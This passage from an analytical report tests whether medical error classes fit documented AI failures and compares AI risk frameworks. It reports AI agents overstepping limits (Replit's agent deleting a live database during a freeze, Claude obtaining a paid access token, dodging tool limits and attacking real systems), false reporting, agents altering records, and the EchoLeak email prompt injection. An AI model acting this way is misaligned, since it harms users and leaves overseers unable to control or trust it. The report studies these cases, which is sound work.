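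None of these remedies is designed for a saboteur. A poisoner doesn't need training, and a more convenient procedure won't change their intent. Checks may still hinder poisoning, but unlike a tired colleague, a poisoner can study them and choose a method that avoids them.

### The conditions behind the act

Sorting an act correctly doesn't explain why it happened. In *Human error* (2000), Reason contrasts two ways of looking for the cause. Investigators who take the "person approach" focus on the individual's carelessness, forgetfulness or poor motivation, and respond with retraining, discipline and posters. Those who take the "system approach" assume that people will make errors even in the best organisations, and ask why the defences failed.

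He compares those defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, colleagues' checks and procedures each have holes, which open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice is behind it, but a hazard can reach the patient when holes in several slices line up.

The holes have two sources. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient, and they include violations as well as slips, lapses and mistakes. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and the people who write procedures. Conditions such as understaffing, time pressure and unreliable alarms can go unnoticed for years. In the 5-milligram case, the slip is the active failure. Latent conditions might include software that accepts a tenfold overdose and a pharmacy with too few staff to question it.

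Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which can be swatted one at a time but keep coming, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. He argues that the exact form of the next slip is hard to predict, but managers can find and correct a latent condition before it hurts anyone. In the metformin case, the pharmacist eventually closed the shop and rang the area manager, and two hours later a second pharmacist arrived from another branch. The extra pharmacist did more to address the cause than a warning to be careful would have.

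British studies of trains passing red signals support the same idea. They found that a few signals accounted for a very large proportion of the incidents. If careless drivers were the main cause, the incidents should have been spread more evenly. More likely, those signals were badly placed or hard to see. Prescribing software can cause errors in the same way, for example by listing an inappropriate drug next to a likely choice on a drop-down menu.

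*Disturbing the Doxa of Patient Safety* criticises the system approach for treating clinicians who cause harm as well-meaning people who didn't know better. It cites the inquiry into appalling care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, which highlighted a lack of leadership and compassion rather than of knowledge. The objection to assuming good intentions is fair, though poor leadership is itself a condition that affects how individual staff act. Reason doesn't excuse everyone either, and wants organisations to agree on a line between blameless and blameworthy acts as part of what he calls a just culture.

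### How well do people agree on the labels?

Studies of related classifications give some idea of how reliably people can sort errors by cause. In *Causes and types of voluntarily reported unintentional medication discrepancies in care transitions*, two junior researchers independently assessed 992 incidents in which a patient's medicines had been recorded or supplied wrongly. They chose the same cause in 73.5% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa:

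kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two researchers scored 0.62, described in the study as moderate agreement. That score implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 30% of cases. The researchers settled all their disagreements through discussion, but that doesn't show that another pair would have reached the same decisions.

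Their categories also didn't require raters to make the hardest distinction, between lapses and violations. One category, "intervention errors", covered departures from standard procedure, including cases where staff hadn't checked the patient's medicines at all. Forgetting that check is a lapse, but skipping it to save time is a violation. Raters would probably have agreed less often if they'd had to separate the two.

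Reviewers tend to agree more on what went wrong than on why. In *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, pharmacists compared their counts of prescribing errors and the types they had assigned from 17 categories, with kappa scores of 0.82 to 0.84. The two studies used different materials and categories, so the gap in agreement isn't a precise measurement. Some gap is expected, though, because the record shows a wrong dose but often not the reason for it.

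People without special training do worse. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed short animated incidents to 449 health professionals, managers and public representatives in Spain. Participants classified each behaviour as an honest error, as at-risk (leaving out a safeguard, often because the danger seems small) or as reckless (consciously disregarding a serious risk). Their answers matched the researchers' classification 48.4% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. Agreement was highest for reckless behaviour, at 67.4%. The researchers had set the reference answers by consensus after a pilot, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the participant was wrong. But the results suggest that people find it hard to tell an error from a knowing shortcut, even when they have all seen the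 same incident.

### The problem of hindsight

Raters in real investigations also know the outcome. *Why Do Errors Happen?* describes hindsight bias, which makes things nobody noticed at the time seem obvious afterwards and encourages reviewers to settle on a single cause. A reviewer who knows the patient died may find it hard to believe that the doctor simply forgot. Dekker's *Discontinuity and Disaster* accordingly treats blame for medication errors as something people negotiate after the event.

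Reason's own questions are partly responsible for this problem. He identifies a mistake by asking whether the plan achieved its aim, so a reasonable plan that fails through bad luck could count as a mistake, while a foolish plan that happens to work would not. Judgements about violations can also depend on the outcome. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in 1988, most of the workers who followed the emergency instructions and gathered in the accommodation area died, while some divers who disobeyed and climbed down survived. Reason calls the divers' action a "correct violation", but he could do so only because he knew where the fireball went. WHO's definition of an error reduces this problem because it depends on whether the plan was incorrect, not whether it failed.

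Defenders of the classification can reply that the labels describe what someone intended and knew at the time, which a later death doesn't change. Investigators can therefore try to judge the act without considering its outcome. Lorenzo and colleagues left fatal outcomes out of their films for this reason. Hospitals can also study near misses, where no injury can influence the reviewer. For example, a nurse might connect the wrong patient's blood but notice before the transfusion starts.

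Researchers can also ask the people involved. In *Design of a study on suboptimal cognitive acts in the diagnostic process*, a researcher discussed questionable decisions with the treating physicians before she and an internist classified the decisions as slips, lapses, mistakes or violations. This gave the raters information about intention that the patient records might not contain. But some interviews took place as late as eight months after the patient left hospital. Physicians may have misremembered their decisions by then, and one who had deliberately skipped a required test would have had a reason to say they forgot it.

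These doubts matter less when a hospital is deciding what to redesign than when it is judging one person. Even if raters mislabel some incidents at random, a few hundred reports can still show that most dosing errors begin at the same menu. But a bias towards labelling violations as lapses would distort the totals too, and collecting more reports wouldn't correct it.

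## Does the medical classification fit documented AI failures?

Investigators can interview a doctor who prescribed the wrong dose. After an AI failure, they more often have to work from the output, a company's statement and perhaps a court record. The following procedure tests how well Reason's classes fit that kind of evidence:

1. List each party whose actions contributed to the failure, such as the model, its developer, the deployer, the user or an outsider.
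2. Ask about each party separately. Did the action go as planned? Was the plan sound? Did the party knowingly break a rule? Did it want the harm, which for a falsehood means wanting someone to believe it?
3. Record the evidence for each answer.
4. Score how well the classification fits that party.

The classification fits a failure fully if the evidence is enough to answer all the questions and put each action in one class. It fits partially if one class is the most likely, but an answer is missing or depends on treating a model's behaviour as if it followed a plan. It doesn't fit if no class applies or the evidence isn't enough to choose between two.

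Asking whether the plan was sound, and not whether it succeeded, follows WHO's definition of an error and leaves less room for hindsight.

The sorting and scores in the table are this reference's own. They cover nine incidents that attracted publicity, so the totals don't show how often each class occurs. Other raters might disagree with some of the scores, as raters often do in medicine.

| Incident | Party | Likeliest class | Main evidence | Fit |
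|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper adds invented sentences to transcripts | Whisper | Slip | Repeated runs on the same recordings | Partial |
| | Maker of a hospital tool built on Whisper | Violation | OpenAI's warning about high-risk uses | Partial |
| Google's AI Overview reports a joke as fact | AI Overview | Mistake | The article it cited | Partial |
| Lawyers cite invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* | ChatGPT | Mistake | Court record | Partial |
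| | The lawyers | Mistake, then violation | Sworn testimony | Full |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | The agent, when deleting | Violation | The user's instructions | Partial |
| | The agent, when reporting | Error or lie | The user's account | None |
| Grok raises a political topic unprompted | Whoever changed its instructions | Violation | xAI's statement | Partial |
| | Grok | No class | The changed instructions | None |
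| Claude sends police a false tip | Claude | Mistake | Its instructions and the tip | Partial |
| | Whoever wrote its instructions | Lapse or mistake | Anthropic's report | None |
| Claude obtains vote counts without paying | Claude | Mistake or violation | Anthropic's statement | None |
| Chatbots repeat claims from the Pravda network | The network's operators | Sabotage | What they publish | Partial |
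| | The chatbots | Mistake | Their answers and citations | Partial |
| Air Canada's chatbot misstates a fare rule | The chatbot | Slip or mistake | The customer's record of the chat | None |

Only the lawyers fully fit the classification, and they were the only people in these incidents who had to explain themselves to a judge under oath. Of the ten entries for models, six fit partially and four do not fit. A model could fit fully if a log showed that it had written a sound plan and then done something else, but none of these incidents has a complete public log.

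### Does a model have a plan to depart from?

A slip is a sound plan carried out wrongly, so a model can make one only if it has something like a plan. OpenAI's speech transcription system, Whisper, is a good test case because its task is simple.

For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through the transcription system Whisper twice in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper transcribed many of the recordings very accurately, but for 187 (1.4%) it added text that nobody had spoken. In one recording, the speaker said only to pick the bread and peanut butter. The first transcript went on to describe softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second described dipping sticks in egg wash.

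Other additions were more worrying. When one speaker described a boy with an umbrella, the transcript added that the boy had killed several people. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful, because they added violence, made up facts about people or gave a false impression of authority.

These additions look like slips. Whisper usually got the spoken words right, but it was more likely to invent text when a recording had a larger share of silence or background noise. This partly explains why the rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Some of the added phrases were also very familiar. After a speaker retelling *Cinderella* trailed off, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!", a stock ending for online videos. This resembles what Reason calls under-specification, in which a frequent and familiar response fills the gap left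 by missing information.

It is less clear whose plan the addition departed from. OpenAI built Whisper to transcribe speech, so an extra sentence departs from OpenAI's plan. But judging models by their developers' plans would make every error a slip, even when a chatbot repeats a myth it learned from its training text. An agent's written plan would be better evidence, but Whisper doesn't write one.

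It may be more useful to classify failures by what the model can do. A failure is a slip if the model gets the same task right under slightly different conditions, and a mistake if it is wrong every time. In a slip, the model had the ability it needed but failed to use it on that occasion. By this standard, the models in Simhi and colleagues' study slipped when they got questions wrong that they had answered correctly six times out of six.

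We can do a rough version of this check with Koenecke and colleagues' figures. Two runs of 187 recordings produced 374 transcripts, of which 312 contained invented text. The other 62 must be clean transcripts of recordings that went wrong in the other run, so Whisper invented nothing on one of its two attempts for about a third of the recordings. That share is probably too high for its inventions in general, because the researchers found candidates by comparing the two runs for differences and would have missed any invention that was identical in both.

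Whisper's internal activity might provide more direct evidence. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could detect signs of hallucination in the activations of the part of Whisper that processes audio. Adjusting these activations cut the rate of invented text on recordings without speech from 86.88% to 27.33% in Whisper large-v3. This shows that the activations differ for risky recordings, but not that the model had planned to produce no text when there was no speech.

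The label "slip" is also a poor guide to remedies. For a doctor's slip, a check or a forcing function works better than more teaching. Whisper has something like a forcing function, a setting that skips silent stretches of audio. But further training also works on Whisper, and Aparin and colleagues describe their method as approaching the results of fine-tuning. A developer who classes an error as a slip therefore can't rule out retraining.

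When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, after an update to Whisper, only 12 still produced inventions. But the problem has lasted. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. This isn't comparable with the earlier 1.4%, which came from interviews. Whisper's errors can also spread further than a doctor's slip usually does. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained other transcription models on Whisper's output, so a defect in Whisper can pass to those models as a latent condition.

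The people who deployed Whisper need a separate entry. An Associated Press investigation, published by Fortune (2024), reported that hospitals were using a transcription tool built on Whisper, although OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in high-risk settings. The tool's maker, Nabla, knew that Whisper could invent text. Nabla's decision to use it was a violation without any wish to harm if OpenAI's warning counts as a rule, or a possibly mistaken judgement if the warning was only advice.

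### Trusting the wrong source

The error about bee-powered computers is easier to classify. According to *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about them as fact in February 2025. It reported the story's contents correctly but wrongly treated the story as news.

This resembles Reason's rule-based mistake and his example of the GP who assumes during an epidemic that a feverish child has flu. Treating an article that reads like a news story as a report of real events nearly always works. A more accurate summary of the article would have been just as false, so the system needed to detect signs that the article was a joke, such as its original date. The fit is only partial, because nothing public shows how the system assessed the page.

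The writer of the joke doesn't fit any class. They made no error and, as far as anyone knows, broke no rule, but the article became a hazard once a search system presented it without its context. Reason's idea of a latent condition describes this better than any of his categories of unsafe act. It also covers Google's decision to put summaries above search results without a reliable check for satire.

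Chatbots that repeat the Pravda network's claims probably make the same kind of mistake, although the dispute over data voids leaves the cause of any one answer uncertain. The network's operators come closest to sabotage because they republish false claims in bulk, but there is no reliable account of whether they believe those claims or meant them for chatbots.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer the wrong rule about bereavement fares, while the airline's website gave the right one. Nobody disputes that the answer was false, but a transcript of the conversation can't show what kind of error caused it. If the chatbot had access to the right rule and garbled it, that was a slip, and the airline would have to fix how the chatbot words its answers. If its designers had given it the wrong rule, it carried out a bad plan correctly, and the airline would have to correct the stored rule.

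### One false citation, two kinds of error

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued the airline Avianca over an injury. Steven Schwartz, one of his lawyers, used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and it invented several. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief in March 2023 without reading any of the cases it cited.

Avianca's lawyers soon told the court that they couldn't find the cited cases. When the judge ordered copies, Schwartz and LoDuca filed extracts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the chatbot had answered that it was. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, and fined them and their firm $5,000.

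The acts in this event belong in different classes. Schwartz testified that he had thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine and hadn't realised it could make cases up. If so, relying on it was a mistake. LoDuca's signature was a violation, because American federal courts require lawyers to make reasonable inquiries before they sign a filing. Once Avianca questioned the cases, Schwartz's excuse no longer applied. The judge put much of his emphasis on this later period, when the lawyers stood by the cases instead of admitting the problem.

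So a single false citation can be both a model's mistake and a lawyer's violation. The two have different causes, and correcting one wouldn't correct the other. If the model invented fewer cases, LoDuca would still be signing briefs he hadn't checked, while a careful lawyer would have caught the invented cases before they reached the court. Similarly, when the pharmacist supplied the wrong strength of metformin, a shortcut let through an error that a full check would have caught.

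ChatGPT's part is harder to classify. Inventing citations looks like a knowledge-based mistake, since the model filled a gap with something plausible. But a junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney disease affects a dose has no reason to stop, whereas a model may have some signal that it lacks information about a case. Naboulsi's experiments suggest that the tendency to supply citations on request comes largely from post-training. If a model has plans, the bad one here may have been to produce a citation whether or not it had a real one to supply.

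The case was an early example of a common problem. A public database of court decisions about material invented by AI systems, kept by the Paris legal researcher Damien Charlotin, had more than 500 entries by November 2025. Many of the people involved had no lawyer. Someone representing themselves may not know that chatbots invent cases or that anyone has to check them, so a filing that is a violation when a lawyer submits it could be a mistake when a layperson does.

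The right class can also change over time. Schwartz's explanation was believable in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. A lawyer who offered it today would have to explain how they had missed three years of warnings. The lawyer's error may have moved from mistake to violation because the profession now knows about the risk, even though the model's error is still in the same class.

### When does a workaround count as a violation?

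In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, quote the agent's admission that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". Lemkin also reported that the agent had filled a database with invented people and had told him he couldn't restore the deleted data, but he then restored it.

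The deletion looks like a violation, but a violation requires the person to know the rule when they break it. For a model, that comes down to three things that evidence can support separately:

- The rule existed.
- The rule was in the text the model was processing.
- The model treated the rule as applying when it acted.

Lemkin's instructions establish the first two. The agent's confession is weaker evidence for the third, because the agent wrote it afterwards in reply to an angry user, and language models are good at producing the apology a situation seems to call for. A better test would be to take a copy of the conversation from just before the deletion and repeatedly ask the agent, in neutral terms, whether a freeze was in force. If the agent said yes every time and still went on to delete the data, "violation" would be a reasonable label.

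The false reports can't be classified. The agent may not have known how Replit's restore function worked, and it may have treated the invented people as test data. Or it may have been covering up a failure. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing each message with the tool output the agent had received by then, which Lemkin's account doesn't allow.

Replit's contribution is clearer, because its product let an agent that was still writing software change the live database. The company responded by separating development from the live database. Wang and colleagues describe a similar weakness at Amazon, where an agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access. Kiro bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A system that enforced the second approval would have stopped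 Kiro, whether or not it represented the rule internally.

The same question arises for several actions by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts them into four groups:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
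- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching pages.

Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) relays Anthropic's account of a case in the third group, which involved the US state of Georgia. Claude was collecting public data for an internal statistics project when it found an old version of a state agency's website that gave visitors access tokens. It requested one without being asked to, and used it to get vote counts that the state normally sells. The case is a useful test of the violation class, though it involved no falsehood.

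A person who used the old page to avoid a fee they knew about would have committed a violation, while someone who found the page and assumed visitors were welcome to its tokens would have made a mistake at worst. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Claude had read about the fee before it requested the token. Calling the act a "bypass" describes its result, but also makes it sound deliberate.

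Limits in a tool are even more ambiguous. If Claude's fetching tool fails to open a page, the cause could be a rule or a technical fault. A model trained to find ways round faults may also find ways round rules unless something distinguishes the two.

Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", according to a Korean summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. This closely resembles the necessary violations of British Rail's workers, who couldn't do their job within the rules. The remedy is similar too. Anthropic thinks it could probably have avoided some of the failures by clearly stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits, though it expects unclear tasks to remain common in ordinary use.

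### Rule-breaking under a false belief

A model may break a real rule because it was given false information about its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In four such tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

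If the models accepted what the testers told them, they made a mistake, because attacking a simulated system is the task in such a test. In that case, the configuration error was the latent condition. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm.

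That result makes the behaviour look less like a simple mistake and more like a violation, or like what Lorenzo and colleagues call recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk. It comes from modified versions of one transcript, so it doesn't settle what happened in all four incidents. Anthropic also reports that the models sometimes tried to stop the task and never tried to hide evidence of their actions. Still, investigators can change one belief and rerun the scenario, which they can't do with a doctor. This is a better way to answer Reason's question about knowledge than guessing from the original transcript.

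The false tip to Philadelphia police could have been put through the same kind of test. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message the model submitted. Writing as a possible witness, the model claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page contained no description.

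Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give personal details or send anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but the instruction is too vague to justify calling the tip a violation. It fits better as a rule-based mistake, because filling in a form with plausible sample text is harmless on many websites, and the model applied that habit to a form where people would act on the answer.

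This classification leaves some doubt about whether Claude was being deceptive. Claude had not seen anyone on any street, and it would presumably have said so if asked neutrally. Its statement therefore probably contradicted what it represented as true, which is one part of the definition of a lie. There is much less evidence for the other part, that misleading someone served a goal. The model may have been completing an example task without treating the police as readers. A rerun could replace the police form with one clearly marked as a demonstration. If the model wrote the same text on both forms, it probably wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Its written reasoning, if Anthropic kept it, would also help show whether it was.

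The people in this incident are no easier to classify. Whoever wrote the instructions may have forgotten to exclude forms, which would be a lapse, or never thought of the danger, which would be a mistake. Either way, slow notification was another weakness in the system. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, more than 11 weeks after the event. The police had flagged the tip as spam and not passed it on for investigation, but they called the delay unacceptable.

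### A model that follows a bad instruction

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a change to Grok's standing instructions "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI said the change was unauthorised, bypassed its code review and broke its internal policies.

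On that account, the person who made the change committed a violation. It could also have been sabotage, as defined here, if they wanted users to believe something they knew to be false. They evidently wanted Grok to give a particular answer, but xAI didn't name them or explain their motive. The company's statement is the only public evidence, and xAI had an interest in blaming one person's misconduct rather than its own decisions.

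Grok itself doesn't fit any class. Chatbots are supposed to follow their standing instructions, and this one did. It was like a nurse who gives the dose on a forged prescription that looks genuine. Calling the nurse's action a mistake because the plan was wrong would direct attention to the nurse when the fault was in the prescription. xAI's response mostly concerned access to the instructions. It promised to publish them, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have staff monitor Grok's answers at all hours.

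This is why the test has to be applied to each party separately. An investigator who applied it only to the model would find either no error or a mistake, and would miss the person who put the answer there.

None of the nine incidents provides good evidence of sabotage by a model, but the classification may still need a class for it. In a set of case studies, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human who was acting on their behalf. Only some of this behaviour is what it calls agentic misalignment, where a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. A model that alters records to protect another model has done more than break a rule to finish a task. If its reasoning or its behaviour under changed incentives showed that it wanted someone to believe the altered record, it would be classed with saboteurs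 rather than with the pharmacists.

### Other ways to classify agents' failures

Several research teams have built schemes for failures by AI agents. The one by Ezell and colleagues is closest to patient safety. They cite the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use and which builds on Reason's work. That system sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions that make them likely, poor supervision and organisational influences.

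Ezell and colleagues keep the idea of a chain of causes but change the causes in it. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are visible failures in one of four functions: observing, understanding, deciding and acting. An agent that adds payments to a website might overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription is, choose an insecure way to collect card details, or implement a good design but leave out necessary error handling. The failure in acting is much like a slip or lapse, and the failures in understanding and deciding are like mistakes.

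Ezell and colleagues explicitly avoid assuming that an agent has human-like mental states. That makes their scheme easier to apply than Reason's, but it also leaves no separate category for knowing rule-breaking. They classify an agent's attempt to manipulate a user into buying a product as a cognitive error, the same broad category as overlooking a line of code. This removes the most important distinction for anyone trying to separate accidental falsehoods from deliberate ones.

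Ezell and colleagues' own case study shows why the distinction is hard to avoid. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. From the public information, the researchers couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as untrustworthy or had recognised this and complied anyway. The first would be a mistake and the second closer to a violation. They list the records needed to find out, including the email, the agent's intermediate prompts and outputs, its written reasoning and the history of changes to its defences.

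Wang and colleagues instead classify what happened between the agent and the people around it. They selected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure, according to whether the problem arose during the interaction, in dealing with an error or over time. All 12 occurred both when users took part in each step and when agents worked largely on their own. One kind, "boundary violation", covers agents that go beyond what users understood they had delegated. It would include both the Replit deletion and the Georgia token, because it depends on what the user understood, not on what the agent knew.

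That helps a designer, who needs to know when the user could have stopped the agent, but it can't show whether the agent had the rule and ignored it. The selection also excluded events that caused no failure or harm, so it would leave out most near misses. Hospitals learn a good deal from these without the influence of hindsight.

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sorted 385 software faults from 40 projects into 34 types. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats between components (28.0%) and changes in software that the agent depended on (21.9%). Most of the 145 developers who reviewed the scheme said it covered the faults they had met. The scheme would probably be more useful than Reason's questions for repairing an agent that misreads a tool's output. It would not help with a falsehood that somebody planted, because the software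 may have worked as designed.

Building these schemes also required human judgement. When two of Shah and colleagues' annotators first decided which projects to include, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.32. It rose to 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria. Reason's questions would need similar refinement before different investigators could be expected to classify AI incidents the same way.

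*OntoPret* (Ellis, Severyn and colleagues, 2025) does use Reason's slips, lapses, mistakes and violations, but to help machines interpret people. One example is a robot on an assembly line that has to interpret a worker walking away from a task. The scheme treats deviation and deception as separate classes that can't overlap, which supports the case for keeping sabotage apart from ordinary rule-breaking. But a person can deviate in order to deceive, and so might an agent that alters a record without permission. The scheme's definition of deception is also too broad for sorting falsehoods. It requires only that someone come to believe something they otherwise wouldn't, so it would include successful teaching.

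### Which classes transfer?

Of the medical categories, mistakes transfer best to AI failures. The distinction between rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes is also worth keeping, because AI Overview needed a better way to assess its source, while ChatGPT needed a way to detect that it had no case to cite. We can apply either label without deciding whether the model had intentions, as long as the system acted as it tends to and this was the wrong thing to do.

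Slips need a new definition, based on whether the model reliably gets the same task right under neutral conditions. For simple systems such as Whisper, separating lapses from slips adds nothing, since these systems have no planned steps to omit. The distinction could become useful for agents that write down their plans. If an agent lists checking its sources as step four but skips from step three to step five, a log would show the lapse more clearly than most hospital records do.

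Reason's first question, whether the person intended to act at all, is unnecessary for models. It excludes involuntary movements such as reflexes, which have no equivalent in a model. His category of optimising violations also adds little, because there is no good evidence in these incidents that a model broke a rule for something like the thrill of it. The question and the category both still apply to the people involved.

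The definition of a violation needs the largest change. Investigators must be able to test whether a model broke a rule knowingly, by showing that the rule was in the model's input and that the model treated it as applying. If they can't show this, "broke a restriction" is more accurate than "violation". The necessary violation is still one of the most useful ideas to carry over, because it draws attention to tasks that an agent can't finish within its limits and to whether the agent has an acceptable way to stop.

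The medical classification needs a category for sabotage, by people or models, and another for a model that faithfully carries out someone else's falsehood, perhaps called "followed a corrupted instruction". Latent conditions need no change, because they don't depend on anyone's state of mind. *New sources of inaccuracy?* already applies the Swiss cheese model to hallucination, with training data, the training process and later checks as the slices. In several of the nine incidents, the evidence is also strongest for the latent condition. Nobody can yet say whether Replit's agent knew it was breaking a rule, but Replit could see that the agent had access to the live database.

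## Where do AI threat models draw the line?

Unlike Reason's classes, which sort acts after they happen, a threat model sorts dangers in advance so that the people who build or regulate AI systems can decide which ones to prepare for. Most of the main frameworks separate intended harm from unintended harm, but they draw the line in different places. When a chatbot repeats a falsehood that someone else planted, the harm may count as intended under one framework and unintended under another.

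### How the frameworks divide the risks

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, hopes to prevent severe harm from AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They describe four areas of risk:

- Misuse: a user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
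- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm through a short series of outputs, without knowing that they would lead to it.
- Structural risks: harm arises from interactions between many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

DeepMind uses "mistake" more broadly than medicine does. Its category also includes slips, because in both cases the system doesn't know that its action will do harm. One of its examples is the AI advice to add glue to pizza to make the cheese stick, which came from taking sarcasm seriously.

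The category also leaves out many errors that most people would call mistakes, because Shah and colleagues define "know" unusually broadly. They say a system knows the reason for a harmful output if that reason is present in the model or its training, even if the model couldn't state it. Flawed training data and badly chosen rewards both qualify, so Shah and colleagues class sycophancy as misalignment. Much hallucination would also be misalignment if Kalai and colleagues are right that models guess because grading rewards guessing. By contrast, a joke about death that upsets a user at a funeral is a mistake, because nobody told the system where the user was. DeepMind's misalignment area therefore includes many falsehoods that this report defines as accidental.

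*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a profile of generative AI's risks from the American standards agency NIST, lists 12 without first dividing them by intent. Three matter for falsehoods. Confabulation, NIST's term for hallucination, means confidently stated false content, including output that contradicts the prompt or the system's own earlier statements. Information integrity covers both unintended misinformation and deliberate disinformation. Information security includes attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning. In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping confabulation under malfunctions and the other two under misuse. Misuse is a poor fit for information integrity, though, because that category includes unintended misinformation.

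That profile may soon change. NIST is revising the parent document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and the White House has instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation. In November 2026 NIST also released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a draft that classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This classification should suit planted falsehoods better than hallucinations, which have no attacker.

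The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are the effects of widespread use on society, such as job losses. It puts fabricated information under malfunctions and manipulation under malicious use, though it notes that AI products can also manipulate people without anyone intending it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models. The code lists four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A large disinformation campaign could therefore be a systemic risk under the European code but malicious use in the international report. The code treats a tendency to hallucinate as a possible source of systemic risk, not as a risk in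 its own right.

MIT's AI risk repository records intent separately from cause. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, instead divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks by who or what is mainly responsible. They treat accidents as amplifying all three rather than as a separate category, and expect most real risks to combine several causes.

### One planted falsehood in six frameworks

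In the Apollo 9 case, the seller meant to deceive, but the chatbot and the shopper did not. The table applies each framework's definitions to the chatbot's answer.

| Framework | Where the case would go | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues (DeepMind) | Mistake or misalignment | Whether the model found the claim through search or learned it in training |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Information integrity, and possibly confabulation and information security | How broadly one reads the definitions |
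| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunction or malicious use | Whether one classifies the answer or the seller's conduct |
| MIT's AI risk repository | Unintentional, by an AI, or intentional, by a human | Which of them one treats as the cause |
| EU code of practice | Probably outside the four named risks | Scale |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse | They count attacks on AI systems as misuse |

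DeepMind's result is the oddest. Misuse requires a user who wants to cause harm, but the seller may never have used the chatbot. The classification then depends on where the chatbot got the claim, even though the shopper would see the same answer regardless. If the chatbot found the claim through a web search, the cause lay outside the model, as with the glue on the pizza. If the model learned the claim in training, the cause was flawed training data, which counts as misalignment.

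This matters because Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan, partly because they argue that ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary, and the Apollo 9 case has one. They say that their risk areas overlap and aren't exhaustive, and they recommend combining the protections for each area that applies. But someone who read only the definitions could easily classify a deliberate attack as a mistake.

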